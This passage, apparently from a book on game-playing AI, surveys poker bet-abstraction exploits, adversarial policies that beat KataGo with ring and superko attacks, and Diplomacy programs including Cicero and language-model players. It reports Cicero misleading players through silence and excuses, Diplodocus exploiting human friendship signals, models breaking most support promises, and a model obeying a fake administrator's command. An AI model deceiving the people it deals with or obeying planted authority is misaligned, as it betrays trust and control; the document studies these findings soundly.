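To separate the effect of missing bets from that of merged cards, Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but modeled only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in. It lost 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the best possible opponent restricted to the same actions. It lost 2,403 thousandths per hand to local best response, which could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. That is more than three times the 750 thousandths it would have lost by folding every hand.

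The simple bluffing game shows how an opponent can profit this much. Suppose a program has entries only for a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet of 20 times the pot, and always treats a given bet size as the same one of these two. If it treats a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized bet, it calls half the time instead of a third, so the opponent should make this bet with strong hands. If it treats a bet of eight times the pot as all-in, it calls only once in 21 times. The opponent can then bluff with any hand for an average profit of (20 × 1 − 8) / 21 = 0.57 pots.

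Soft translation, which chooses randomly between neighbouring bet sizes as Claudico did, reduced the loss to 1,981 thousandths per hand, give or take 224. This was about 18% less than with the fixed reading, but still more than 20 times the loss when bets stayed within the program's own sizes.

Programs from the annual computer poker competition lost even more, over 3,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, but mostly for reasons other than unlisted bets. The 2014 version of Alberta's program lost about as much to an opponent using only the program's listed bets as to one using all 56 sizes, because most of its losses came from merging cards. These figures are also worst cases, since local best response has access to the program's full strategy and a human opponent doesn't. The top three programs in the 2016 competition finished within about 24 thousandths of each other, so ordinary matches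 had given little sign of how exploitable they were.

### Adding the real bet and solving again

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) replaced translation with a calculation during the hand. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after a given sequence of public actions and cards.

A poker player can't solve a subgame without considering the rest of the game. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin that only player 1 can see. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 50 cents if it shows heads and costs 50 cents if it shows tails, or make player 2 guess the face. Player 1 loses a dollar if the guess is correct and wins a dollar if it is wrong. If player 2 guesses heads a quarter of the time and tails three-quarters of the time, player 1 can expect a guess to earn 50 cents when the coin shows heads and lose 50 cents when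 it shows tails. Selling brings the same amounts, so player 1 gains nothing by making player 2 guess. Swapping the sale prices would also swap player 2's best proportions, even though the guessing part of the game would stay the same.

In poker, how to answer a bet similarly depends on what the opponent could have earned by betting something else. The method, called nested subgame solving, uses this fact:

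1. Before the match, the program solves a small version of the game. The result is its blueprint.
2. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, the program builds a new subgame that starts with that exact bet and the real pot. Later bets in the subgame can still come from a short list.
3. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program estimates the most the opponent could have expected to earn using only the listed bets.
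4. It solves the subgame with one extra option, which lets the opponent take that estimated amount instead of continuing. This pushes the program towards a reply that makes the unusual bet no more profitable than the listed ones, whatever the opponent holds.
5. It plays the solution and adds it to the blueprint. If the opponent makes another unlisted bet, it repeats the process.

The program can respond to an unusual bet size without modeling why the opponent chose it. The blueprint contains no information about which hands would make that bet, so the program relies on the estimates in step 3 instead. If they are wrong, the new strategy can be more exploitable than it should be, but Brown and Sandholm found that a few good bet sizes in the blueprint were usually enough for accurate estimates.

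They tested the method in a smaller poker game that ends after the flop. One player could bet half, three-quarters or all of the pot, but the other's model left out the three-quarter bet. The second player's exploitability was 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand with the pseudo-harmonic mapping and 119 with the best version of nested subgame solving. A simpler version, which assumes that both players followed the blueprint until the unlisted bet and has no guarantee of safety, reduced it to 148. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving the game with the real bet included, and the safety refinements added a little more.

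Brown and Sandholm built the method into Libratus, which played four top specialists in January 2017. Libratus began solving subgames when a hand reached the turn, and solved again after every later bet by the opponent. It won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, with a statistical significance of 99.98%. Libratus also differed from Claudico in other ways, including a better algorithm for computing the blueprint and no merging of cards in the late rounds, so we can't tell from the match how much re-solving contributed. The smaller experiment is better evidence of its contribution, because only the treatment of the missing bet changed.

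DeepStack, another program that re-solves the game during each hand, beat professional players at about the same time (Schmid, 2021, *Search in Imperfect Information Games*).

### What makes the repair possible in poker

The rules of poker define every legal bet, including those a designer leaves out of the simplified game. If an opponent makes one of the omitted bets, such as 750, the program can still calculate exactly how it changes the pot and which moves can follow. The owners of the sandwich bots had no complete list of what a validator could do.

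In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy also protects the program without any model of the opponent, which gives the program a clear target. Schmid explains that with three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees this protection, and it's unclear which strategy a program should compute. Re-solving also has to finish before the program must act.

The same approach gives up profit against weak players, which is why some researchers train programs to exploit them, as in *AlphaExploitem* (2026).

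### Language models at the poker table

Language models don't need a list of bet sizes, since they can read any bet as text. But Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *PokerBench* that every model they tested, including GPT-4, fell short of optimal play. Extra training on poker helped.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of several models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, in two simpler games with fixed bet sizes. The models relied on rules of thumb, misjudged their cards, and sometimes acted against their own reasoning. One small model concluded that it should fold and then raised. Some of the larger models beat programs that weren't playing an equilibrium, but all eight lost to the equilibrium solver in the simpler of the two games. Each match lasted only 100 hands, so the exact margins are unreliable. Dai and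 colleagues also trained a model to consult a solver, and it played much better. In no-limit poker, such a model would depend on how its solver handles bets it has no entry for.

The full no-limit game is a harder test. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium and computes its replies during the hand. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) later used the same opponent to test models that received expert advice. In this system, ordinary software works out the state of the hand, selects the relevant rules from a library written by experienced players, and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions.

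| Player | Loss to GTO Wizard AI, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | 57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 |
| GPT-5.3 | 160 ± 30 |
| Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion | 194 ± 41 |
| A program that always folds | 646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 ± 256 |

GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand. GPT-5.5 lost less than a former champion, even without the expert rules. Slumbot uses a fixed list of bet sizes, and Provost and colleagues say this makes it exploitable.

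Some of the models' remaining errors were basic mistakes about their own cards, which a better model of the opponent wouldn't fix. GPT-5.3 made such mistakes in about 2% of hands, usually about whether its cards were of the same suit. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but described its cards as a king and a queen with no pair.

The models' predictability is closer to Claudico's problem. When GPT-5.3 faced an opening raise, it raised again only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could fold all but their own best hands and lose little. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable, but their benchmark can't measure this because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, just as the random guesser in the coin game wins nothing from someone who always shows heads. The models might therefore lose much more to a human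 specialist than the table shows.

A newer tournament lets models learn about each other. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands in batches of 100. Within a batch, each model sees the full record of earlier hands, including the opponent's cards in hands that ended in a fold. Its instructions are to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit the opponent's habits. Ordinary poker rarely reveals so much, so a model that adapts well here may do worse when it has to infer what an opponent folded. The tournament is also a weak test of how the models would respond to a very different kind of opponent, because all ten players are language models with the same instructions.

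## Go programs beaten by players weaker than themselves

Researchers trained an opponent that beats one of the best programs for the board game Go in 97% of games but loses to amateurs. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human. Unlike Claudico, which lost chips partly because its simplified game left out some legal bets, Go programs can represent every legal move.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the whole group.

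### How KataGo learns to judge positions

KataGo, created by David Wu, is the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores continuations, mostly those the network rates highly, and picks a move after a set number of steps. KataGo trains by self-play, and its network learns to predict which moves the search will choose and which side will win. Its training data therefore contains many positions that two copies of KataGo tend to reach, and very few that both copies avoid. Search only partly makes up for this, because it relies on the same network to predict the opponent's replies and evaluate the resulting positions.

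### Training against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, called the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, as anyone who can run a copy of KataGo can, but it had no access to the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

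The adversary's training method was close to KataGo's own, with two main changes. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. Its search also used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but did not simulate KataGo's search, which would have taken far too much computation. Since a new network loses almost every game to a strong opponent, the adversary started against an early version of KataGo. As its results improved, it faced stronger versions, and then KataGo with more search.

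The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and under the scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for that area until it had captured them. KataGo passed before capturing them, and the adversary then passed and won. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

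They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a completely different weakness, which also works against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 search steps per move. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary played only 50 games against KataGo at that setting, so its true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The adversary used 600 steps per move, and giving it more didn't help.

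### The ring

The second adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones:

1. The adversary places a group of stones in an area where KataGo is strong.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring at once.

KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In some games, its estimate swings wildly before settling on a predicted loss, while the adversary's estimate changes much more slowly.

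Wu proposed an explanation in comments on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, such a network could have each stone add its own liberties to the total it receives from one neighbour and pass the result to the next. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the count can keep going round and include the same liberties again. If a ring has two liberties, the count could reach four after a second lap and six after a third. A program that overcounts in this way may delay defending the group, even though the opponent can capture it in two moves.

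Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged and found that breaking the ring of stones fixed the evaluation, even when the group inside it stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared a ring position with one that differed by a single stone and had no ring, and found that the network's activity differed strongly in a few channels of one layer.

Self-play did little to train the network in a better method, because the simple one could fail only when the safety of a large ring was in doubt. Wu estimates that this happens in less than 0.1% of games. Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the overall explanation, and later experiments with a different kind of network cast doubt on the part about convolutions.

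### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its model of these opponents was wrong, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves. It won by the same method as before. Wu also gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged them. An adversary trained against one of these programs would therefore probably do much better.

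Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Others have since used ring attacks to beat several leading programs.

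### What a rating leaves out

Go players, like chess players, often measure strength with Elo ratings, which give each player a single number. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo loses to amateurs, including Tony Wang, who describes himself as a weak player. No set of ratings can represent these results, because KataGo beats amateurs practically every time. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's win rate would put it 623 points above KataGo, so it should beat amateurs practically every time too.

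An agent's average result against many opponents helps predict its results against similar opponents. The ratings on KataGo's training site, for instance, are based on over two million games between KataGo networks. According to the site, they may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. These games would not reveal a weakness that KataGo networks never exploit.

Exploitability measures how a player does against its worst-case opponent. If a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and the players choose colours at random, the value of the game is zero. KataGo with 4,096 search steps lost 97.3% of its games to one opponent, so its exploitability is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. The maximum is 1, so by this measure it is close to the worst possible player, although it is much stronger than the best humans in ordinary games. Someone choosing a program needs to know both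 its exploitability and its strength in ordinary games. The weakness was also hard to find. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited it before they did, although many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. After they published the games, a human could learn the method by studying them.

### Three defences

The ring attack should be easy to defend against, since beginners can learn to avoid it from a short explanation. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

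Wu had already begun the first defence in December 2022, using a form of adversarial training, which means training a program on attacks against it. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from handpicked ring positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network using 4,096 search steps. Tseng and colleagues then beat the networks from December 2023 and May 2024, although the later one had also trained on positions from their earlier attacks.

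The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each of nine rounds, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, although a commenter on the forum post had predicted that this kind of training would make the program forget old defences as it learned new ones. That version still lost often to the adversary from the last round, and to a new one that had never played the intermediate versions.

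In their preprint, Tseng and colleagues (2024) describe how the new adversary exploited a normally sound habit of KataGo's. It got KataGo to build rings containing bamboo joints, which are two parallel pairs of stones separated by a gap one point wide. If an opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the usual reply is to play on the other, which connects the pairs. The adversary threatened to split a joint, KataGo connected it, and the adversary captured the whole ring. KataGo should have captured some of the adversary's nearby stones instead.

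The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained it entirely on its own games. With 32,768 search steps, it played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals. It was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 search steps.

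| Defence | Attack | Program's search steps | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handpicked positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Handpicked positions (December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Handpicked positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring with bamboo joints | 512 | 81% |
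| Nine rounds of training | Ring with bamboo joints | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The bamboo-joint adversary, for example, stopped improving at a 4% win rate against an opponent using 4,096 search steps, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat an undefended KataGo at that setting. But the attackers usually needed much less computing power than the defenders had used in total. The last-round adversary needed 26% as much as the program it attacked, and the bamboo-joint adversary less than 5%. Stopping a known attack takes little computing power, so training against enough attacks might eventually protect a program. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training.

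The transformer result suggests that convolutions alone don't cause the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original adversary's games, the network reduced the measured probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, Ju, Wu and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested also looked good against old attacks.

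KataGo began switching its self-play to transformers in August 2026, and its training site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. KataGo's ratings don't measure whether the transformers resist ring attacks. Someone would have to train a new adversary against them to find out.

### The gift attack

One of the new attacks exploits the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, instead of using a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids it, so the adversary gets another move in the area and rescues a group that had seemed lost. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, well above the 64 it needs to be superhuman,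 but it worked less well than ring attacks against deeper search.

KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its network receives a marker for moves that the rule forbids. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the defences, Wu reported that changing the rule didn't affect the network's predictions for these positions. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are common and harmless in ordinary games. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those shapes.

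### Whether the adversary is outside the model class

KataGo's network determines which lines get most of the search and evaluates the resulting positions. It learned from games between players like itself, so the adversary is outside the class of opponents implied by its training. KataGo can still represent every opponent in principle, because all the adversary's moves are legal and an unlimited search would eventually find the right replies.

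KataGo's immediate blunder seems to me to come from misjudging the board rather than its opponent. Go programs misjudge a ring of stones even when a person sets it up by hand and there is no opponent. If KataGo could predict the adversary's moves perfectly, it would search the right lines but still misjudge any line that ended before the capture, so a correct model of the opponent would probably help without solving the problem. However, the network misjudges rings because it trained against opponents that hardly ever exploit them.

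The gift attack is weaker evidence than the ring attack that the adversary falls outside the program's model class. Wu describes it as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so a little more search often fixes it. Ring attacks still work against programs that search far more or have trained on many rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily.

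Wu puts more weight on the amount and variety of data. Ring fights vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, the number of liberties and the safety of the inner group, and a program that has learned one kind may still misplay another. Self-play explores ordinary fights thoroughly but rarely produces rings, so many separate flaws remain, and each adversary learns to exploit one or two of them. If Wu is right, training on much more varied data could eventually bring ring attacks inside the program's model class. The results so far fit either view, since each defence stopped the attacks it had trained on but not the next one.

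Libratus's remedy of adding the opponent's actual move to its model of the game and solving again wouldn't help KataGo, which already computes exactly how each move changes the board. KataGo can't reliably evaluate the resulting position, and its search depends on the same network that makes the mistake.

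## Diplomacy programs among players with other conventions

The board game Diplomacy has seven players who need one another's help, so a program can lose because its partners expected it to do something else, a risk it doesn't face in Go or two-player poker, where its only opponent wants it to lose.

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. If nobody does, the players can agree to a draw. A common scoring system then gives each player the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. The seven scores add up to 100%, so an equal share is 14.3%.

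### Why a support order has to match

Players write orders for all their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and fleets can carry armies across water. Each unit has a strength of one, each support adds one, and an attack succeeds only if it is stronger than the defence. *No Press Diplomacy*, by Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), gives the example of an army in Marseille that supports an army in Paris moving to Burgundy. The support order names both the unit and its destination, so it adds no strength if the Paris army goes anywhere else or stays where it is.

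Suppose England has an army in Burgundy, and France (in Paris) and Germany (in Munich) both want it gone. Either can attack with the other's support.

| | Germany supports France's move | Germany moves to Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| France moves to Burgundy | England loses Burgundy | Both attacks fail |
| France supports Germany's move | Nobody attacks | England loses Burgundy |

If both allies mainly want England out, this game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one for each way of attacking. A French player used to the first and a German player used to the second will both move, and both attacks will fail. Both conventions are sensible, and neither player can fix the problem by playing their own part more skilfully.

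An equilibrium strategy prevents this kind of loss only in two-player zero-sum games, where the opponent's best response is also the reply that hurts the first player most. At equilibrium the opponent is already playing that reply, so any other strategy leaves the first player at least as well off. Diplomacy is also zero-sum, since the scores always add up to 100%, but this argument fails with seven players. When Germany moves instead of supporting France, both countries lose and England gains.

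Players can agree on a plan if they are allowed to talk. In the no-press version, also called gunboat, they cannot send messages and have to signal through their orders. Paquette and colleagues found that in human games without messages, 7.7% of supports for another player's unit made the difference between success and failure, compared with 23.6% in games with private messages.

### DORA among strangers

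Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA to play without messages, entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10^20 possible sets of orders in a turn, so DORA considers only a few dozen for each power. It chooses its orders as follows:

1. A neural network proposes likely sets of orders for every power.
2. A second network estimates how good the resulting positions would be for each player.
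3. An algorithm computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, and DORA plays its own part of it.

During training, both networks learn from the result. DORA also tries small changes to promising sets of orders and adds any new set that does clearly better. Because the same network proposes everyone's orders, DORA's model of the other six players comes from games against itself.

To test DORA, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead. The "human-started" program uses most of DORA's method, but its networks first learned from human games, and it kept proposing human-like orders throughout its training games.

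| Program playing alone | The other six | Score of the lone program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started program | 0.5% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started program | 2.2% |

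Differences in skill can explain the human-started program's results with SearchBot, because it does well alone among copies of SearchBot and SearchBot does badly in the reverse case. They can't explain the results between the two runs of DORA. If one run were stronger, it should score above 14.3% when alone among copies of the other, but both score far below that. The runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point. Most likely, each learned its own conventions, so a lone outsider keeps offering help the others don't use and relying on help they don't give.

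More training can worsen a program's results among players with other conventions. The human-started program scored 36.3% among SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated the proposals in its training games scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates. Training was moving the programs away from the human habits that SearchBot had learned.

Paquette and colleagues had already seen a sign of this drift in their program DipNet. After it first learned to imitate human players, 10.2% of its supports for other powers made a difference. After self-play, it supported other powers more often, but only 5.3% of those supports made a difference.

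### The two-player version

DORA also learned a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria. It played 26 games against five leading human specialists, including the top-ranked player, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Players in this version have no partners whose conventions matter, and training without human data was enough to beat the best humans.

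A program trained only to exploit DORA beat it 90.5% of the time. Like the Go programs that lost to adversarial policies, DORA was exploitable even though it could beat the best humans. If players alternate sides, the value of the game is a 50% score, so DORA's exploitability is at least 40.5 points out of a possible 50. Unlike any human opponent, the exploiter started with copies of DORA's networks and could calculate on every turn how likely DORA was to choose each set of orders.

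DORA's equilibrium is approximate and covers a short list of orders, so the usual guarantee doesn't apply. In one game, an earlier version had a French army deep in Austrian territory and rated its position highly. Austria had more than four million possible sets of orders, and two of them would destroy the army. The program had considered neither, but human players quickly found them. As with Claudico's missing bet sizes, the calculation left out the opponent's best legal move. The final version of DORA finds this reply, and letting it search for extra orders during play reduced the exploiter's win rate to 85.8%.

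### Staying close to human play

The same lab, by then part of Meta, dealt with the problem of conventions by making departures from human play costly. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, have each player in the program's calculations maximise

u(π) − λ D(π, τ).

Here π is the player's strategy, a probability for each possible set of orders, and u(π) is its expected score given what the others do. The anchor τ is a network's imitation of human players. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance in Berk's theorem, and the weight λ sets how much that distance costs. If Q(a) is the expected score from orders a, the best strategy gives them a probability proportional to

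τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

In an invented example, humans choose orders A 90% of the time and orders B 10% of the time, but B would raise the expected score by five percentage points.

| Weight λ | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% |
| 0.1 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.3% |
| 0.0001 | almost 100% |

With a large weight, the program imitates people, including their mistakes, and with a very small one it plays almost entirely for the score. If two conventions are equally good, Q is the same for both, and the program chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, whatever the weight. Self-play makes this choice arbitrarily. The calculation also applies the penalty to the other players, so the program predicts that they will usually follow human custom but depart from it when they have enough to gain.

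No single weight describes every player, so the program, called Diplodocus, draws each player's weight at random from a range, which runs from 0.0001 to 0.1 after the first turn. It then chooses its own orders with a weight of 0.0001. Diplodocus therefore plays almost entirely for the score while allowing for partners who mostly follow custom.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six humans and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. The tournament also included two other programs, DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned the best response to a pure imitation of human play.

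| Program | Average score over 50 games | Rank among the 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The margins are standard errors. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is nearly three times its standard error, but its lead over BRBot could easily be due to chance. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. DORA scored close to an equal share, so unfamiliar conventions seem to have removed any advantage it had over these players without making it far weaker than them.

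Conventions were only part of DORA's trouble. Three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which program was which. One said that DORA misjudged what humans were likely to do and that, when playing Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect that Russia wouldn't attack. The same expert also criticised its tactics, and another saw easily avoidable blunders unrelated to cooperation.

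One expert noticed that when another player declined Diplodocus-High's favoured alliance, the program often kept proposing it instead of looking for another partner. The penalty makes the program's habits more human on average, but it doesn't enable the program to recognise when a particular person won't cooperate.

### When people misread the program

Human players also had trouble predicting Diplodocus. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop another of Meta's Diplomacy programs. Germany traditionally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it built mostly fleets early in the game, which left its western border weak. Most French players had a chance to attack but didn't. Zijlstra says they saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets.

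In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres, which in gunboat usually means war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units when they didn't need it, a common human signal of friendship. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left an opening, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. A program that has learned human conventions can use them to coordinate, but also to exploit people who trust them.

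### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta also introduced in 2022, plays the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. It uses a network trained on human games to predict each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far. These predictions are the anchor τ, and a planning step then shifts probability towards orders that would benefit that player more.

The planning step partly protects Cicero against lies. Suppose Germany promises support, and the network estimates a 70% chance that Germany will keep its word and a 30% chance that it will attack. If attacking would raise Germany's expected score by five percentage points, planning with a weight of 0.05 lowers the predicted chance of support to 46%. Cicero then chooses its own orders and writes messages that fit them.

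In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, but these results don't show how much its conversations helped. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, using 24 games that each had two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games, compared with about 14 expected if everyone had been equally good. Its average number of centres was also higher than the humans' with each of the seven powers.

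To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each round of negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the other player then submitted a suggested order that hadn't been in that player's plan.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

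Cicero also broke fewer promises. The researchers' software detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough, since only about half of the cases the software flagged were real.

People suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected other humans, in 14.4% of messages compared with 7.1%. They also labelled about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, but only 2% of those to other people. They knew that programs were taking part and became good at spotting them, so some of this may have been distrust of machines in general. The same distrust may partly explain Cicero's low success at persuasion.

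In a separate experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other. Three copies in each game could send messages, which were either ordinary language, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies sending the best kind of message gained about 0.2 more centres than those sending random ones, which was within the margin of error, while copies playing France gained 2.8 more than those playing Russia. This suggests that Cicero wins mainly through strategy, but the players shared the habits of one program, so they had less need to talk than unfamiliar players would.

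Cicero could mislead people without lying. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero planned to attack someone, it often stopped writing to them. Any honest message would have revealed the plan, and a filter rejected messages that would hurt Cicero's position. After upsetting a player it was still trying to work with, it would often apologise for not seeing their message in time. People usually accepted the excuse the first time. The silence came from a definite plan, though it may look like freezing. An observant player could learn to use this clue against Cicero.

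### Language models as players

Cicero needed special training, but general-purpose language models can now play the full game without it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, but 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid.

Duffy and colleagues found that four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, compared with 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Some of the broken support promises may reflect incompetence rather than betrayal, because the models' support orders were often invalid. Either way, a partner's attack that depends on the support will fail.

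Mistral-Small, a small model, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, more likely because it had a poor grasp of strategy than because its opponents were unfamiliar. Instructions to play more aggressively reduced this to 24.1%, even though they contained no new information about the opponents.

Mistral-Small was also easy to manipulate. In another test, it controlled six powers that all considered Turkey an enemy, while other models played Turkey and tried to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these methods, but changed the powers' attitudes more than twice as much. The rules of Diplomacy give no player such authority, so a model that plays only by those rules would have no reason to obey.

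Training language models on Diplomacy may bring back the problem of drift. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied Qwen3-235B as it learned the game by reinforcement learning with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Several habits changed so much that other models could use them to tell early games from late ones. These included switching languages mid-conversation and adopting a Napoleon persona. The study doesn't show whether a penalty like Diplodocus's would have prevented these changes, because it included no comparison run with one.

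Newer models have often played only each other. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a version of Diplomacy set in ancient China, each with its own historical persona. The personas may produce different strategies, but the copies share their training. Good results in such games would not show that Claude can coordinate with people or with other companies' models. DORA's success among its own copies, for example, did not carry over to games with a second run of DORA.

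## Language models in repeated games with unfamiliar opponents

In a seven-player game like Diplomacy, it is hard to work out what a language model expected each of the other players to do. Laboratory games usually have only two players with two choices each, and the opponent is often a short program that the researchers wrote, so they know exactly what the model should have expected it to do.

### What a model class means without a list

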